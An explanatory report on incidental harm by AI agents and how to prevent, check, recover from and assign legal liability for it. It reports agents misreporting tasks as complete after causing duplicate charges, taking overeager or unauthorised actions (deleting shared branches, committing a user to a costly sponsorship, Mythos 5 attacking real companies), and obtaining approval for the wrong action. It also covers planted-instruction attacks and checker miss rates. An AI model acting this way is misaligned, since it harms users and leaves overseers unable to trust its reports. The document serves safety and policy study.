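The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique code that the agent attaches to a request and reuses if it retries. The service acts on each key only once, so a delayed original request and its retry cannot both take effect. When Li changed the services so that every risky action accepted a key, agents used keys in 98% of runs without further prompting, and the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off their first attempt or made up a new one for the second.

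Waiting before checking is a weaker substitute for keys. When the delay was always 90 seconds, waiting two minutes worked 99% of the time. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour worked 84% of the time, while keys worked 92% of the time without any waiting.

An incomplete way to check whether an action succeeded can be worse than none. When agents could not look up the result, the strongest models usually asked a human operator, and they duplicated the action in 13% of runs where the first attempt had succeeded or would succeed later. When they could look it up, they trusted what they saw and duplicated the action in about 30% of such runs. After causing a duplicate, agents in the main experiment reported the task as completed 90% of the time, so a user who read only the report would not know anything was wrong.

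### Approval prompts that people stop reading

Labeling a tool as risky has an effect only if the system acts on the label when the agent tries to use the tool. The simplest arrangement is an approval gate, which holds the action until a person agrees to it. Claude Code used to require approval for every command and file change. Anthropic found that people pay less attention to the prompts as they see more of them, which it calls approval fatigue.

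By August 2026, users were approving 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is not alarming in itself. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work, which suggests they read some requests carefully.

A more direct test used 1,053 paid testers who did not know what it was measuring. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the ordinary one in a prompt. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own at stake, so people may be more careful with their own files. Still, the drop over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue.

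In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the alternative mentioned in the PocketOS case, in which a second model checks risky actions. This mode has been the default on several of the company's plans since August. Read-only actions, such as searching files, run without a check. So do edits within the user's project, because programmers can review them in the project's history. For other actions, the second model decides whether the user authorised them.

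The checker is mainly meant to catch the two kinds of error seen at PocketOS, overeager actions and honest mistakes. Anthropic's records include other examples. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a software project), and the agent also tried to delete the copies on the shared server. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. The checker treats anything the agent decides for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

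The error rates given earlier are for two stages working together. Comparing them with the first stage alone shows what the product gives up for convenience:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick first check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| With a slower second look at whatever the first check blocked | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more overeager actions through. Anthropic's choice is understandable, since blocking one harmless action in twelve would annoy people, and some would switch the tool off. When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it has to ask a person.

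The checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, who blocked far fewer. Those commands were easier to recognise than the real overeager actions. Anthropic also reviewed sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That comparison is weaker, because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work. Anthropic sells the product, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

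### What labels miss

An approval gate that relies on labels can fail when a label is wrong. Waghmare and Sufi found that an AI-suggested label marked a browser's search tool as having no effect, although the tool could also write its results to a file. Their own draft label for saving a set of changes in Git was wrong in some circumstances, because the recommended undo lost part of an unfinished merge. Their system puts tools it has no information about in R4, which is a sensible default, but a wrong label is more dangerous than a missing one because nothing prompts anyone to check it.

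Even when an action is correctly labeled, the agent can ask the user to approve the wrong thing. In EffectWorld, the simulated user approves every proposal the agent makes. When a user asked for a reply to someone who had never written, one trained model offered to reply to a different message, got approval and sent the reply. The checking program counted the email as confirmed. A real user might have noticed the mistake, but results from the testers in Anthropic's study suggest that many would not.

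Harm can also come from a series of steps that are each harmless. Reading a salary list changes nothing, and emailing a summary to a client may be routine, but together they could reveal everyone's pay. Waghmare and Sufi address this with a rule that treats any outgoing action as R4 once the agent has read data, unless the user has approved the destination in advance. They applied it to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including 29 runs in which planted instructions had led the agent to do something harmful.

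| When the system asks | Prompts in 1,209 ordinary runs | Harmful actions it would have paused |
|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Before every write | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| By class, with the rule for outgoing actions | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

The rule caught 11 more harmful actions than asking before every write, with nine extra prompts. It caught those 11 only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak. The labels did not reduce the number of prompts, so they do not relieve approval fatigue. Asking only about severe actions would have required considerably fewer prompts but missed most of the harm. The recordings also can't show whether a person would have refused approval.

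Other combinations are harder to write a rule for. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, asked three leading models to grade the severity of agents' actions, and all three missed every case where the harm escalated over several steps.

### Recovery after harm

Some harm will get past any gate, so agents also need to know how to respond afterwards. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang et al., 2026) used 1,130 comparisons between pairs of recovery plans to study what people want from an agent that has just caused damage. People tended to prefer quick plans that dealt with the immediate problem over more thorough ones. Priorities varied with the situation, and people cared more about being consulted when the case involved mental health support.

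They then trained a small model on these judgments to choose among ten plans proposed by Claude Sonnet 4.5. To test it, they built BackBench, 50 tasks that begin after something has gone wrong. In one, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company-wide chat instead of the accounting team's private channel. A good recovery deletes the message, checks that only the accounting team can open the file, posts it in the right place and tells the people concerned what happened. About 67% of the time, human judges preferred the recoveries chosen with the trained model to those of Sonnet 4.5 alone.

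People often disagreed about which plan was better. Pairs of raters scored 0.15 for agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An agent that follows the average preference will therefore disappoint many users, so it should probably ask before starting a large repair if there is time.

Li and colleagues accept that some harm is irreversible and that recovery can only limit it. Deleting the message doesn't help if colleagues have already opened the spreadsheet. Their method also assumes that someone has detected the harm. If an agent charges a customer twice and reports success, as most did in LIMBO, nobody has a reason to start recovery.

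## Legal standards for harm without intent

Courts often decide who pays for harm by asking what the person who caused it wanted or knew. That question is hard to apply to an AI agent, which may have no state of mind in the legal sense, and the people behind it usually neither wanted nor expected the harm. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose asking instead whether the people and companies that built and used the agent took reasonable care.

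### Four standards of liability

| Standard | Who is liable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Someone who wants the harm, or knows that it is substantially certain to follow | A technician wipes a former employer's records in revenge |
| Recklessness | Someone who is aware of a serious risk and goes ahead without good reason | A technician reads a warning that a folder may be in use and deletes it anyway |
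| Negligence | Someone who takes less care than a reasonable person would, even if they never noticed the risk | A technician deletes a folder without thinking to check whether anything uses it |
| Strict liability | Someone responsible for the source of the harm, without any proof of fault | A careful manufacturer sells a phone charger with a hidden flaw, and it starts a fire |

In *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, Rapp calls recklessness one of the most poorly understood concepts in tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for US criminal law, a person is reckless only if they consciously disregard a risk. When Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5 reckless, it used the word more loosely, to describe a tendency in the model's behaviour.

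### Ayres and Balkin's proposal

Ayres and Balkin of Yale Law School worry that a rule requiring intention could leave nobody liable when a machine causes harm. Defamation is one of their examples. In the United States, a public figure who sues over a false statement must show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Suppose a chatbot invents crimes and attributes them to a politician. If the chatbot has no intentions, the politician cannot show this about the chatbot, and its developer may never have thought about the politician.

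The test is lenient to speakers because people who fear a lawsuit may keep quiet about things the public should hear. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason does not apply to a program, which has no political liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. This is true of the program, but its developer can still fear lawsuits. A company facing many of them might train its chatbot to refuse all questions about politicians, including those it could answer accurately.

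They suggest two remedies, both already common in law. Courts could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They could also apply an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what anyone was thinking. Where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain and use an AI program would owe reasonable care. Where the law already demands more, as it does of a financial adviser who must put clients first, replacing the human with an AI agent would not lower the standard.

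People and companies could be liable for harm an agent causes in three ways. Someone who uses an agent could be liable for what it does on their behalf, much as an employer is liable for what an employee does at work. A company could be liable for designing, training or supervising the agent carelessly. And a company that hosts a program for others could be liable if it failed to guard against foreseeable harm.

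The first route can be hard on users. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay that, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, users cannot escape a contract by saying they did not know what their agent was doing. This protects the other party, who had no way to see the user's instructions. Yao would instead have courts use the agent's log to find where it departed from the task the user authorised, which could move some responsibility to the developer.

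An objective standard also avoids some difficult questions. A court could ask whether Anthropic and its contractor had taken reasonable care to disconnect the test from the internet, without deciding whether Mythos 5 really believed that the companies it attacked were simulated. Contracts and network settings are much better evidence than a model's account of its beliefs.

### The Hand formula

"Reasonable care" still needs a measure. The best-known one comes from the American judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a barge that sank in New York harbour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore for 21 hours. During that time a tug's crew failed to secure the barge properly, and it drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank with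 its cargo. Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours and therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Hand expressed the reasoning as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

In a hypothetical example, a software firm uses an agent to maintain a client's database. For $500 a year, the firm could keep a separate copy that the agent cannot reach. Without the copy, there is a 1% chance each year that the agent will cause a $200,000 loss. The expected annual loss is 0.01 × $200,000 = $2,000, which is more than $500, so going without the copy is negligent. It would be negligent at any probability above 0.25%. This calculation assumes that the copy prevents the whole loss. If it prevented only a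 fifth, it would save an average of $400 a year, less than the copy costs, and going without it would not be negligent.

Now suppose the loss can happen only if the agent interacts with an old billing program in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. The true risk is still 1%, but a court judges the firm by what it could have known beforehand.

| | Foreseeable loss | Loss nobody could have foreseen |
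|---|---|---|
| Probability a reasonable firm would have estimated | 1% | 0.01% |
| Expected loss on that estimate | $2,000 | $20 |
| Cost of the precaution | $500 | $500 |
| Negligent to leave it out? | Yes | No |
| Client's loss if it happens | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The client loses just as much in the second case but has no claim for negligence. System accidents will often be like this.

Liability depends heavily on how precisely the firm had to foresee the harm. For Hand, it was enough that the barge's owner could foresee that someone might do hurried work carelessly in a busy wartime harbour. The owner did not have to predict which rope would fail. A firm that lets an agent delete files can likewise foresee that the agent may delete the wrong ones, even if the firm cannot predict the exact chain of events. Yao accepts that such general foresight can establish a duty to take care, but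 thinks it does not settle how to divide the blame between user and developer.

Foreseeability also changes over time. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that negligence claims against users may become more relevant as the dangers of agents become better known. After the deletion at PocketOS, a company would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected an agent to delete a live database. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes using an AI system's own risk predictions as evidence of what was foreseeable, as courts already do with manufacturers' internal risk assessments. Such evidence could help victims, but its use might also tempt companies to keep fewer records of these predictions.

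### California's AB 316

In lawsuits over harm that AI allegedly caused, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the rule took effect on 1 January 2026.

*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, reports no known case of a defendant successfully arguing that an AI system was responsible for its own actions. It cites a failed attempt in Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

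The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. The final text expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, and victims must still prove their case. In the example with the old billing program, the software firm could not blame the agent's autonomy, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the interaction, so AB 316 does little for the victims of a true system accident.

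### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the old rules still govern earlier products. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrects the original date of 9 December, which would have left products launched on that day under neither set of rules.

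The new directive expressly counts software as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer is liable without proof of negligence if its product is defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer. It also remains responsible for defects it later introduces through updates, and it cannot use a contract to avoid liability to an injured person.

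Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain losses. The examples below assume that the agent was defective.

| What the agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Gives a patient the wrong dose of medicine | Yes, including medically recognised psychological harm |
| Overheats a boiler and burns down a family's home | Yes |
| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes, because the family does not use them for work |
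| Deletes a company's customer database | No |
| Loses a customer's savings in a bad trade | No, because financial loss alone is not on the list |

The last two rows matter because much of the harm in recent incidents was to businesses and their data. PocketOS could not have claimed under these rules. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive's protection for people with JPMorgan's terms, under which customers bear the losses the bank's AI agent causes. Victims may still have claims under national law or a contract.

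Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult with a complicated AI system. Under the directive, courts can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

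Even these rules may not cover an interaction that nobody could have foreseen. When judging whether a product is defective, courts consider the "reasonably foreseeable" effects of other products used with it. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This is harder to prove than reasonable care, and member states may remove the defence for some products, but the defence still makes the directive less strict than its reputation suggests.

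### Useful systems and uncompensated victims

A stricter rule would make an agent's operator pay for all the harm the agent causes. The main objection is that this could discourage useful systems. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each year an agent earns its operator $1,500, saves the operator's customers $1,000, and causes unavoidable accidents that cost outsiders $2,000 on average. The agent does more good than harm, but an operator that had to pay for every accident would lose $500 a year and would switch the agent off unless it could charge customers more.

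*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that private insurance is a more efficient answer to unexpected losses, as it is for car accidents and medical bills. Insurance spreads a loss that would ruin one person. But if potential victims have to buy it, they pay for a risk that the operator creates, and the operator has less reason to reduce it.

Under a negligence rule, the outsiders bear the $2,000 loss whenever the operator has been careful, and they may bear it even when the operator has been careless. Geistfeld notes that many tort scholars expect negligence and product defects to be infeasible to prove in most AI cases, because it is hard to see how the systems reach their decisions. Strict liability seems fairest for outsiders who never chose to deal with the agent, such as the Philadelphia police. Businesses that buy an agent can negotiate over who bears the risk, although a small company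 may have little power to change a large supplier's terms.

European politicians are divided over the same question. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger and wanted the rules to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, already provides a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, also defends the Act as sufficient in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). But safety duties and compensation serve different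 purposes, and a company that complies with every safety rule can still leave a victim with a large bill.

### Legal duties for the agents themselves

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes placing legal duties directly on AI agents. An agent would be a "legal actor", with duties but no rights, and would not have to become a legal person like a company. In high-stakes settings such as government, the law would require developers to design agents that refuse illegal orders. Lawsuits are a weak safeguard in government because officials and the state often have immunity. Developers and users would keep their own responsibilities.

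O'Keefe and colleagues see machine intentions as less of a problem than Ayres and Balkin do. Courts cannot read human minds, so they already infer people's intentions from circumstances. For an AI agent, the evidence could include its instructions, its training and, with caution, its written reasoning. Courts could also drop the mental element and ask whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

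That last test resembles Ayres and Balkin's objective standard, but it applies to the agent's conduct instead of the company's. A careful company can still have an agent that behaves unreasonably. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite, addresses this case. It would make developers of certain models strictly liable for some harm to third parties when the model does something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human did it.

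Obeying the law would prevent only some incidental harm. An agent could delete a company's payroll templates without committing any crime. A duty not to break into computers would also have had limited effect on Mythos 5, which had persuaded itself that its targets were not real.

Legal duties are also difficult to enforce against an AI agent. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) presents a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that legal personhood for AI agents is neither necessary nor sufficient. Companies, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but each acted through human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace. An AI agent may have no such person behind it. It also has no money of its own, so even if a court found that it had broken a duty, a person, company or insurer would have to pay the victim.
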